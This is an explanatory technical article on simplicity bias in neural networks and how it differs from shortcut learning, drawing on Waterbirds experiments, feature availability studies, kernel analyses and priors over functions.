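# Simplicity bias in neural networks and how it differs from shortcut learning

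## What simplicity bias means, in outline

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a machine-learning system to fit its training data with simple functions when more complex ones would fit as well or better. Researchers study it mostly in neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit the same data in many ways. They have used it to explain both why networks do well on new data and why they sometimes fail badly when conditions change.

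Both can happen in a network that classifies bird photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds, in which a network has to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. They cut each bird from its photograph and pasted it onto a new background of open water or forest. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The network can therefore classify the images by the bird or by the background. Using the background gives the right answer 95% of the time and requires little more than telling trees from water.

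Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on the 4,795 pictures until it labelled every one correctly. On new pictures mixed in the same proportions, its accuracy was 97.3%, but on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background it was only 60.0%. The rarest combination, waterbirds on land, had 56 training pictures. When they stopped training early instead, average accuracy was 93.8% and accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%. A network that used only the background would score 95% on average and zero on the worst combination, so the early network behaved much like one, although other mixtures of rules could produce the same two numbers.

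Which rule the learner tends to find is a separate question from whether that rule will hold on new photographs. The second depends on where the photographs come from. The background rule fails at a lake where the ducks spend the afternoon on the grass. If the photographs keep the training proportions, the rule is still right 95% of the time, and its only drawback is the other 5%, which a network that had learned to use the bird itself could have classified correctly.

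Simplicity bias is an explanation of which rule a learner finds. Its role is clearest when the training data don't favor one rule over another. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a version of Waterbirds without the mismatched images, so every training image pairs the bird with its usual background. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background then both fit the training set perfectly, so the choice between them depends entirely on the learner.

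The simple rule can also be the reliable one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the clue that does not carry over to new conditions is the complicated one, so a bias towards simple functions keeps the network from relying on it.

### The basic terms

"Learner" here means everything that determines what training produces, apart from the data: the architecture (how the network's units connect), the initial parameter values, the optimiser that adjusts them, and the rest of the training procedure. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defined a learning algorithm in much the same way, with the example of a particular network trained for 100 passes over the data by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a set learning rate. SGD, the usual optimiser, repeatedly takes a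 small batch of examples, computes which change to the parameters would reduce the error on them, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction.

These components are grouped together because researchers still disagree about which one the bias comes from. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) cite work that finds the bias in networks before any SGD training, and they single out the ReLU, a common activation function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested how much SGD adds to what the architecture already supplies. They compared small image classifiers trained by gradient descent with ones whose weights were drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training set. The trained networks generalised better, but their advantage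 generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. This suggests that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. The networks were tiny, with weights restricted to two values, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including the proportions in which they occur. Ordinary test data are fresh examples from this source, and "changed conditions" means a source with different proportions or different content. The Waterbirds test set can be used to measure accuracy in both cases. Sagawa and colleagues put equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background, scored every combination separately, and then weighted the scores by the training proportions to get the 97.3%. The 60.0% indicates that accuracy could drop if those proportions shift.

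A feature is a property of the input that predicts the label, perfectly or in part. The bird's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label is meant to hold wherever the model is used. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not under the changed conditions of interest. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training distribution, which is 0.95 for the background. A feature's availability is how easily a given learner can extract and use it. Paren (2026) takes both terms from earlier work by Hermann and colleagues, and notes in *Sometimes less is more* that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity.

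A neural network with fixed parameters assigns a label to every possible input. This assignment is the function the network computes, and two networks with quite different parameters can compute the same one. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) use a toy problem in which the functions are easy to count. The inputs are the 128 strings of seven bits, and each gets a label of 0 or 1. If a network is trained on 64 of the strings, the other 64 can still take any labels, so $2^{64}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, functions fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked among these at random would do no better than chance on the unseen strings.

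A learner that generalises must favour some functions over others, and inductive bias is whatever produces that preference. Simplicity bias is one form of inductive bias, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as a preference that exists even before training.

Calling a function simple requires a measure of complexity. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. No procedure can compute this length for every object, so researchers compress the object (for a function, the list of its outputs) and use the compressed size instead.

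Other measures include the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary and how rapidly the output varies as the input changes. Paren finds no consensus among them, but expects that they would mostly agree outside specially constructed functions. That is a reasonable guess, though experiments on simplicity bias often use such functions.

### The size of the network and the complexity of the function

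"Learner complexity" can mean either the size of the network, measured by its number of parameters or layers, or the complexity of the function it ends up computing. A larger network does not necessarily compute a more complex function, though people often assume it does.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates simplicity bias with a polynomial. It fits a curve with many terms, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$, by minimising the error plus a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$. Because $\gamma^j$ grows with $j$, this penalises a coefficient on a high power of $x$ much more than the same coefficient on a low one. If the data fall on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the one with the smallest penalty sets everything above the linear term to zero. If the data follow a more complex curve, the solution uses higher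 terms as needed. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, a plain fifteenth-order one and a fifteenth-order one with the penalty on three regression problems. The penalised polynomial, which had as many parameters as the plain fifteenth-order one but a strong bias towards simple functions, did as well as or better than the others at every training set size.

Neural networks usually have no graded penalty like this, but large ones can show a similar bias. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on number sequences generated by a small formal language in which they could measure complexity directly. The model gave higher probability to the less complex sequences, and this preference was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. GPT models with random, untrained parameters also favored less complex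 sequences. Wilson adds that, after training, larger networks can be compressed into less storage than smaller ones, and calls the reason an open question.

The bias can also change while the network's size stays the same. Mingard and colleagues used one architecture, ten layers of 40 units with the S-shaped tanh activation, and varied only how widely they spread the random initial weights. A wide spread weakened the bias towards simple functions, and the trained networks made many more errors when the target function was simple.

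It is less clear whether size itself strengthens the bias. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, expected that once a network is big enough to express every function in question, adding parameters would make little difference to how probable each one is. The larger versions of GPT-3 were also better models overall, so comparing them with the smaller ones does not isolate the effect of size. In Paren's comparison, the transformer (the architecture behind language models) showed a stronger simplicity bias than the multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers) and had about 35 times as many parameters, but the two also differed in architecture, learning rate and regularisation. It is safe to conclude only that we cannot infer how complex the resulting function will be from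 the parameter count.

Arpit and colleagues distinguish a network's representational capacity, the functions its parameters can express, from its effective capacity, the functions training could reach across all possible data sets. Both are very large for modern networks, which can fit even random labels. Simplicity bias concerns which function training does reach on a particular data set.

### Three definitions, and where the term came from

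Researchers define simplicity bias in three ways. The first is as a prior over functions, meaning that parameters drawn at random, before any training, produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. The second is as an order of learning, in which networks learn simple functions first and complex ones later. The third is as a preference among features. When several features each predict the label, a trained network relies on the simplest one.

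Each of these would need a different experiment in the bird example: examining networks with random weights, testing one network repeatedly during training, or swapping the backgrounds after training. A positive result in one does not guarantee a positive result in another. For example, a network might learn the background first and still end up relying on the bird.

The term comes from a puzzle about generalisation. Classical learning theory suggests that an overparameterised model, which has more parameters than training examples, will memorise those examples and do poorly on new data. Yet overparameterised neural networks do well on new data. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues made the puzzle harder by showing that these networks can fit images with random labels, which means they are able to memorise.

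Arpit and colleagues replied that on real data, networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. In one test, they trained a network for a single pass through the data from 100 random starting points. With real images, the network got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong across the runs, which suggests that some fit an easy shared pattern and others do not. When they replaced the images with noise, the differences between examples looked like chance.

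Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the phrase "simplicity bias" to neural networks the following year. They built on a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, which bounds how often a random input can yield a complex output and had already worked for RNA folding and a model of option prices. They argued that the map from a network's parameters to its functions behaves the same way, and that the bias helps networks generalise because real problems tend to have simple structure. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) emphasised the optimiser instead in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They argued that SGD finds a simple classifier early and retains what it has learned from it, even as it goes on to fit every training example.

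All of this work presented the bias as beneficial. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, linked it to failures. They objected that nobody had defined "simple" precisely, and that earlier studies had praised the bias in settings where all the predictive features were simple, so its harms could not appear. In data sets that combined simple and complex features, they found that networks used the simplest feature and ignored the rest. They conjectured that this tendency extends beyond their own data sets, and proposed that it helps explain why networks fail when conditions change.

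Later work gives some support to both views. Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions on more than 20 data sets, without requiring the result to be simple. For image classification, they found functions close to the standard ones, which suggests that the usual bias suits that task well. For regression, where the network predicts a number, and for many tables of mixed data, the best activation functions led to more complex and more accurate solutions than ReLUs did.

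## How simplicity bias differs from shortcut learning

Shortcut learning, unlike simplicity bias, concerns what happens to a trained model when conditions change. To identify a shortcut, we have to specify the new conditions and what we wanted the model to do. Some researchers treat the two terms as synonyms, and the Waterbirds dataset is a common example of both.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

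*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. In its simplest example, a three-layer fully connected network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly labelled new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

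"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. The widest group contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel, even though images in both classes contain white pixels. A narrower group labels the training images correctly. Some of these rules fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. The rules that also work on those new images include shortcuts and the intended solution. Only a test on systematically different images can separate them, because the intended solution still works there and the shortcuts fail.

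At least three rules for telling the stars from the moons pass every ordinary test. A network can use the shape, the position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Varying the positions shows that the position rule is a shortcut, and varying the sizes shows that the pixel-counting rule is one too, though it works if the sizes never change.

Whether counting pixels or checking the position is the shortcut depends on the test, not on their complexity. The two are about equally simple for a network that receives raw pixels, since each requires only a weighted sum of the pixels and a threshold.

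Whether a solution counts as a shortcut also depends on what people want. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although most people would expect a network to use shape. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the article in The Gradient, they add that shape and position both solve the training task, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape.

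Geirhos and colleagues treat simplicity as one possible cause of shortcuts. They list four influences on which solutions are easy to learn: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) and the optimiser. SGD's tendency to find simple functions falls under the optimiser, but the architecture can matter just as much. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position rule so easily. The "easiest" solution, which Geirhos and colleagues say networks always learn, therefore depends on the particular learner.

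The same trained model can take a shortcut in one setting and work as intended in another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scans, and using that hospital's pneumonia rate. This worked at the hospitals in the training data, but the network did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

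### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other and the correlation arises by chance or from a third variable. Some machine-learning papers use similar wording. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) describes spurious correlations as statistical but not causal, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes them as coincidental or due to an outside variable.

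*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined how 287 papers used the idea of spurious correlation and found a causal definition in only 12 of them, or 4%. The most common concern, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation would not generalise to new data. Other concerns were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (36%), that using it would do harm (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could raise more than one. Sorting papers this way takes judgement, so the exact percentages matter less than how rare the causal definition is.

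Relevance and resemblance to humans both depend on what the developer intends. Generalisation depends on whether the correlation is stable, and a correlation can be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, so someone could use moonlight to predict the tide.

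Causal definitions of a spurious feature also need to consider both directions of causation. A definition that only required that the feature not cause the class would wrongly count a bird's shape as spurious, because shape does not cause species. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, therefore requires that neither the feature nor the class causes the other. It then calls such a feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a sign of the class, so whether a feature is spurious depends partly on the model.

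Stability is the most useful criterion for separating shortcuts from simplicity because researchers can test it by changing the conditions and measuring what happens. However, they have to specify the change. Bell and Wang complain that papers rarely do, and point out that no correlation holds under every possible change. Using an unstable feature can even be the right choice if conditions stay the same. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, in the regression problems they studied, relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

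Some authors define spurious features partly by how easy they are to learn. Marty and colleagues first describe them as unreliable properties that are easy to extract, although they then study one that is hard to extract. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) observe that researchers often use "spurious", "shortcut" and "easier" interchangeably, while measuring easiness in very different ways. This makes it hard to test whether networks learn spurious features because they are simple, since part of the answer is already fixed if spurious features are simple by definition.

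### Simple or complex, reliable or spurious

A feature can be simple or complex, and either kind can be reliable or spurious. In the table, "simple" and "complex" are relative to the other feature in the same image.

| | Reliable | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The digit in a digit-and-photograph collage, if the photograph becomes random | The background in Waterbirds, if birds appear in unusual places |
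| Complex | The bird in Waterbirds, under the same change | Watermarks on images of digits, if the set of watermarks changes |

Each collage in the experiments by Teney and colleagues combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, and in training either half is enough to identify the class. The researchers then tested the networks on collages in which one half was random. A network that uses the digit gets the right answer when the photograph is random, but if the digit is random, the same network, trained on the same images, has learned a shortcut.

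Syntactic attention, through which the language model BERT tracks grammatical relations between words, is another simple and reliable strategy. A bias toward such strategies doesn't make the model fail when conditions change, though it may still keep the model from learning something richer that would improve accuracy.

A shortcut need not be simple. The watermarks used by Marty and colleagues are arbitrary patterns that a network has to memorise. A network that memorises them can perform well on ordinary test data but fail when the patterns change, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut.

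Simplicity bias can also do harm where there is no obvious shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that it can widen performance gaps between groups even when the data set contains the same number of examples from each group. This happened because some groups were more complex for the model than others.

### The argument from simplicity bias to shortcuts

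Researchers who explain shortcuts by simplicity bias usually argue along these lines:

1. The learner prefers simple functions.
2. The spurious feature is simpler than the core feature.
3. The spurious feature is predictive enough in training.

Therefore, the trained model relies on the spurious feature.

The preference for simple functions is a property of the learner, while how predictive the feature is depends on the training data. The feature's relative simplicity also depends mainly on the data, though partly on how we measure complexity. On this point, Shah and colleagues hypothesized that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. Only the word "spurious" concerns deployment. If we replace "spurious feature" with "background", the argument still explains why a network uses the background, but no longer implies that the network will fail in deployment.

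Changing a network's activation function can change which features it relies on, even when the training images stay the same. When Teney and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the collages, it relied on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. They then searched for an activation function that would improve accuracy on the photographs, and a network using it relied more on them. Its accuracy was still lower than that of a network trained on images whose digits did not predict the label, and after enough training it again relied mainly on simple features. The search also had the benefit of validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label.

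If the spurious feature is the more complex one, as with the watermarks, the same bias favours the core feature.

How predictive a spurious feature must be before a network relies on it varies widely. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images with a simple spurious picture in the top half and a complex core picture in the bottom half. When the top half predicted the label perfectly, the network relied on it alone and scored 0% on the worst group. When the top half was right 99% or 95% of the time, the network learned the core feature well and could use it when the researchers removed the spurious one.

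Qiu and colleagues studied a more artificial task, where both features were rules applied to strings of bits. Strengthening the spurious correlation made little difference to how long a network took to learn the core feature until the correlation passed a threshold, after which the time rose sharply. Even at a strength of 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but it had an unlimited supply of new examples. With the limited training images in Waterbirds, an imperfect background clue was enough to cause serious errors.

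The Waterbirds dataset also shows a gap in the argument. A rule that uses only the background mislabels 5% of the training images, or about 240. A network that Teney and colleagues, among others, would call a shortcut learner can still label every training image correctly, so it must treat those 240 differently, perhaps by memorising them. It is therefore not obvious that using the background with 240 exceptions is simpler than using the bird. The argument works best when the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly, or early in training, before the network has fitted the exceptions.

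### Why some authors merge the terms

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives "shortcut learning" as another name for simplicity bias, which it describes as the tendency to learn only the simplest features even when others would also be useful. In the paper's example, a network can tell swans from bears by any one of the background, the animal's colour and its shape, but a network that uses all three will be more robust than one that uses only the background.

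Their formal definition is narrower. It applies to a model $f$ if a small part of the input space, with $k$ dimensions out of a much larger number $d$, determines its output. If $P$ extracts that part of an input and $P_\perp$ extracts the rest, then

$$f(Px^{(1)} + P_\perp x^{(2)}) \approx f(x^{(1)}).$$

If we combine the part of the input the model uses from one example with everything else from another, the output is nearly the same as for the first example. The definition also requires that a separate model trained only on the rest of the input reach high accuracy, so the first model must be ignoring something useful.

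Morwani and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer relies only on the one feature that separates the classes with a straight boundary, however many others could separate them with a more complicated boundary. The proof assumes that the features are independent once the label is known. Morwani and colleagues also found low-dimensional dependence in networks trained on real images, including the Waterbirds dataset.

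This definition does not require the feature to be spurious. If the feature the model uses remains reliable, the model meets the definition without having learned a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. Using "simplicity bias" and "shortcut learning" interchangeably has a rationale, because a model that relies on a single feature has no backup if that feature fails. That risk is a reason to worry about simplicity bias, but it does not make the bias the same thing as the failure.

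*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) combines the two concepts even more closely by defining simplicity bias as over-dependence on simple, weakly predictive features at the expense of more complex, more predictive ones. This definition excludes cases in which the simple feature is the more predictive one.

Teney and colleagues make a causal claim instead, concluding from the collages that shortcut learning is "a side effect of the simplicity bias". Their experiment shows that a learner's inductive bias affects which feature it uses. It is weaker evidence that simplicity is the part of the bias responsible, because they selected activation functions for accuracy on one half of the image, not for complexity. They also warn that inductive bias and simplicity bias are not interchangeable. Simplicity bias probably causes some shortcuts,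 including those in the collages.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied how much a network's use of a feature depends on the feature's predictivity and how much on its availability. They generated data in which they could control the two separately.

Each example has a label $y$ of $-1$ or $+1$ and two hidden features, a potential shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. The features are random numbers with variance 1 and means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, so their signs tend to match the label. A feature's predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that its sign matches the label, and it increases with $\mu$. In most experiments, the core feature's predictivity was 0.9 and the shortcut's was no higher.

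The network does not receive the two numbers directly. Hermann and colleagues multiplied each by a random direction $w$ in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor $\alpha$, then added the results:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Raising $\alpha_s$ relative to $\alpha_c$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. They used ratios up to 64.

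Some use of the shortcut makes sense, because two imperfect clues can be better than one. The researchers therefore compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

To measure reliance, they took 900 combinations of the two features, spread evenly over a grid, and checked how closely the classifier's decisions followed the sign of each feature. The score runs from $-1$ for a classifier that uses only the core feature to $+1$ for one that uses only the shortcut. The researchers used a correlation of 0.6 between the features within each class. With that correlation and, for example, a predictivity of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut about 0.4 times as much weight as the core feature, so a network that ignored the shortcut would not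 be optimal either.

Networks trained on 3,200 examples favoured the more available of two equally predictive features. When the shortcut was available enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive. These results were averaged over ten runs.

The bias also depended on the network's depth and activation function. With a ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks showed more bias on the same data. With equal predictivity and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than networks with linear units. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the effect.

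Hermann and colleagues then encoded the two features in images, using the shortcut to set the colour of a circle and the core feature to set the colour of a square. They placed both shapes at random, made the circle up to five times as large as the square, and trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network used for Waterbirds. When the two colours were equally predictive, a larger circle increased the network's bias towards the circle. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

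Whether the circle is large or small, the network has to find a shape, read its colour and apply a threshold, so enlarging the circle does not make its rule simpler. Availability and simplicity are therefore different properties, and a feature can become a shortcut because it takes up more of the image. Amplifying a feature, which means multiplying it by a constant, also leaves the form of the rule unchanged. The amplified feature would still be simpler by some measures of complexity, since a network can read it with smaller weights, but not by measures based on the shape of the decision boundary.

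A feature's availability can also depend on its simplicity. In a separate experiment, Hermann and colleagues kept the features at the same scale but passed the core feature through extra layers of a random network, so that recovering it required a more complicated function. The trained networks relied more on the other feature.

They found similar effects in photographs. In a version of Waterbirds where the bird's predictivity was 0.99, raising the background's predictivity reduced accuracy on images with mismatched birds and backgrounds much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the networks rely more on the bird.

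### What kernels add to the explanation

Hermann and colleagues also gave a theoretical account based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Training an extremely wide network is approximately equivalent to predicting labels with a fixed kernel, which the architecture determines. This makes the network much easier to analyse.

They calculated how the network's predictions respond to a small change in the amplification of each feature. In a linear network, the response was the same for both features, whatever their amplification. In a ReLU network, the difference between the responses had the same sign as

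$$(\alpha_s\mu_s)^2 - (\alpha_c\mu_c)^2.$$

Greater amplification can therefore make up for a feature's lower predictivity. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as amplified.

The formula gives the direction of the bias but little indication of its size. The two responses have the same first eight derivatives and first differ at the ninth. The calculation also assumes that the examples in each class lie very close together, and it replaces the true ReLU kernel with an approximation. The experiments are better evidence that the bias is large enough to matter.

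*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops the assumption that examples lie close together and finds that linear networks can learn shortcuts too. The paper divides the training data into clusters. Most examples are in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, such as waterbirds on water, and a few are in clusters where it does not.

The network's output can be split into components, one for each eigenfunction of the kernel. With learning rate $\eta$, the error in a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks over time $t$ in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so the network learns components with larger eigenvalues faster. When the cluster averages are of similar size, components that line up with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

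The imbalance can remain after training. If the averages of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the component for cluster $k$ has size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its average and $\sigma_k^2$ its variance. Suppose one cluster has 47.5% of the data and another 2.5%, and both averages have length 1. If every cluster has a variance of 0.1, the weights are about 0.83 and 0.20. If the variance is 0.001, they are about 1.00 and 0.96, and the imbalance almost disappears. This is why the assumption made by Hermann and colleagues matters.

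The two results are still compatible because the studies measured different things. Hermann and colleagues varied how much a feature was amplified and tested whether a network relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. Lim and colleagues varied how common each cluster was, and their formula describes the linear function with the lowest squared error on the training distribution. Much of the reliance they found may be statistically justified as long as the distribution stays the same. It becomes a problem when the proportions change, even if the learner has no excess preference for the shortcut.

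Shortcut learning also doesn't require a preference for simple functions over complex ones, at least if "simple" means having a straight decision boundary. A linear network can learn shortcuts even though all the functions it can compute are equally simple by that measure. We could reconnect shortcut learning to simplicity by calling the components with large eigenvalues "simple", but those eigenvalues depend on how common the clusters are.

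Lim and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that shortcuts arise because training maximises the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. They showed that a linear network can still favour the shortcut when a penalty on large outputs counteracts margin maximisation, so it cannot be the only cause.

To extend the account beyond linear networks, they measured availability by how closely a set of labels lined up with the top eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. This evidence is partly circular, since the researchers chose the shortcut labels by examining which labels the network tended to predict. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

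A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner of most images from one class. When Lim and colleagues enlarged the patch from one pixel to a 7-by-7 square, it became more available to a two-layer ReLU network, but the rule was still to check whether the patch was there.

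## Simplicity as a prior over functions

As a prior over functions, simplicity bias means that random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. To make this precise, fix a set of inputs, draw the network's parameters at random from the distribution that normally supplies the starting point for training, and record the label the network gives each input. The complete list of labels is a function, $f$. Over many draws, the share that produce $f$ approaches its prior probability:

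$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim p_0}\left[f_\theta = f\right].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $p_0$ their initial distribution, and $f_\theta$ the function the network computes with parameters $\theta$. The definition does not depend on the optimiser.

The definition does not involve training labels or spurious features. In the version of Waterbirds where every bird appears on its usual background, the background rule and the bird rule are functions that both fit the training set. Each has a prior probability that depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial parameters. We could in principle measure both probabilities without knowing which rule the developer wanted.

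### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that the prior obeys the bound

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. A simplified version of the argument starts with a function $f$ whose probability is at least 1/1,024. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 1,024 functions can be that probable. A program containing a description of the network could compute every function's probability, rank the functions, and identify $f$ by its rank, which takes 10 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of $f$ is therefore at most about 10 bits plus the length of the network's description. That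 description is short because it only has to specify how to fill in the parameters and evaluate the network on each input, so a function with no short description cannot be probable.

This argument implies that any bias in the network will favour simple functions, but it does not show that the network is biased or that every simple function is probable. Valle Pérez and colleagues list conditions for the bound to hold in practice. There must be many more parameter settings than functions, and the map from parameters to functions must be nonlinear. The map must also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs like the digits of $\pi$, which a short program can generate but a practical compressor would score as complex. They call this last condition the least understood.

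The preference has to be exponential because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Even if each complex function is less probable than each simple one, there may be so many complex functions that random parameters nearly always produce one of them. If $P(f)$ is proportional to $2^{-\alpha K(f)}$, the total probability of all functions with complexity $K$ is

$$P(K) \propto 2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

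At $\alpha = 1$ the two exponentials cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. At any smaller $\alpha$, complex functions dominate.

For example, a function on the 128 strings of seven bits can be written as a string of 128 outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the complexity of such strings with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a compression method that divides a string into pieces that have not appeared earlier in it. Repetitive strings need few pieces. The complexity score is the average number of pieces reading forwards and backwards, multiplied by $\log_2 128 = 7$. A constant string scores 7 by definition. If an irregular string needs 12 pieces in each direction, it scores $7 \times 12 = 84$.

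With $\alpha = 1$, the constant function is $2^{77}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$, times as probable as the irregular one. But if the number of functions doubles with each unit of complexity, there are $2^{77}$ times as many functions that score 84 as score 7, so the two groups are equally probable. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the constant function is still about $7 \times 10^{20}$ times as probable as the irregular one, but the group at 84 is about 200 times as probable as the group at 7, so the preference for individual simple functions is too weak to make the simpler group more probable.

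### Changing the strength of the bias

Valle Pérez and colleagues first measured the prior in a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They ranked functions by how often random parameters produced them and found that the function at rank $r$ had a probability close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$. Under this formula, the most common function would appear in about 1.1% of draws, whereas a uniform choice among all $2^{128}$ functions would give each a probability of $3 \times 10^{-39}$. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The researchers could observe only the most common functions, so the formula is an extrapolation for rarer ones.

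These measurements did not show whether the bias or some other property of the networks made them generalise. Testing this required varying the bias, which barely changes in ReLU networks when the initial weights do. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh units in a study first posted in 2023 as *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* If the initial weights of a deep tanh network have a large enough standard deviation, $\sigma_w$, the network enters a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then often receive unrelated labels.

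The frequency and complexity of each function were recorded across $10^8$ sampled sets of parameters. With $\sigma_w = 1$, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network and $P(K)$ was nearly flat, as with $\alpha = 1$. With $\sigma_w = 8$, most of the probability lay on complex functions, but the simplest functions were still an estimated $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function.

Next they trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, labelled by a target function whose complexity they could choose, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. Because ordinary SGD often fails to fit such functions, they used a variant that trains more on the examples the network gets wrong. The network with $\sigma_w = 8$ made many more errors on simple targets than the one with $\sigma_w = 1$. It typically found solutions more complex than the target, while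 the most common solution with $\sigma_w = 1$ was typically simpler. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

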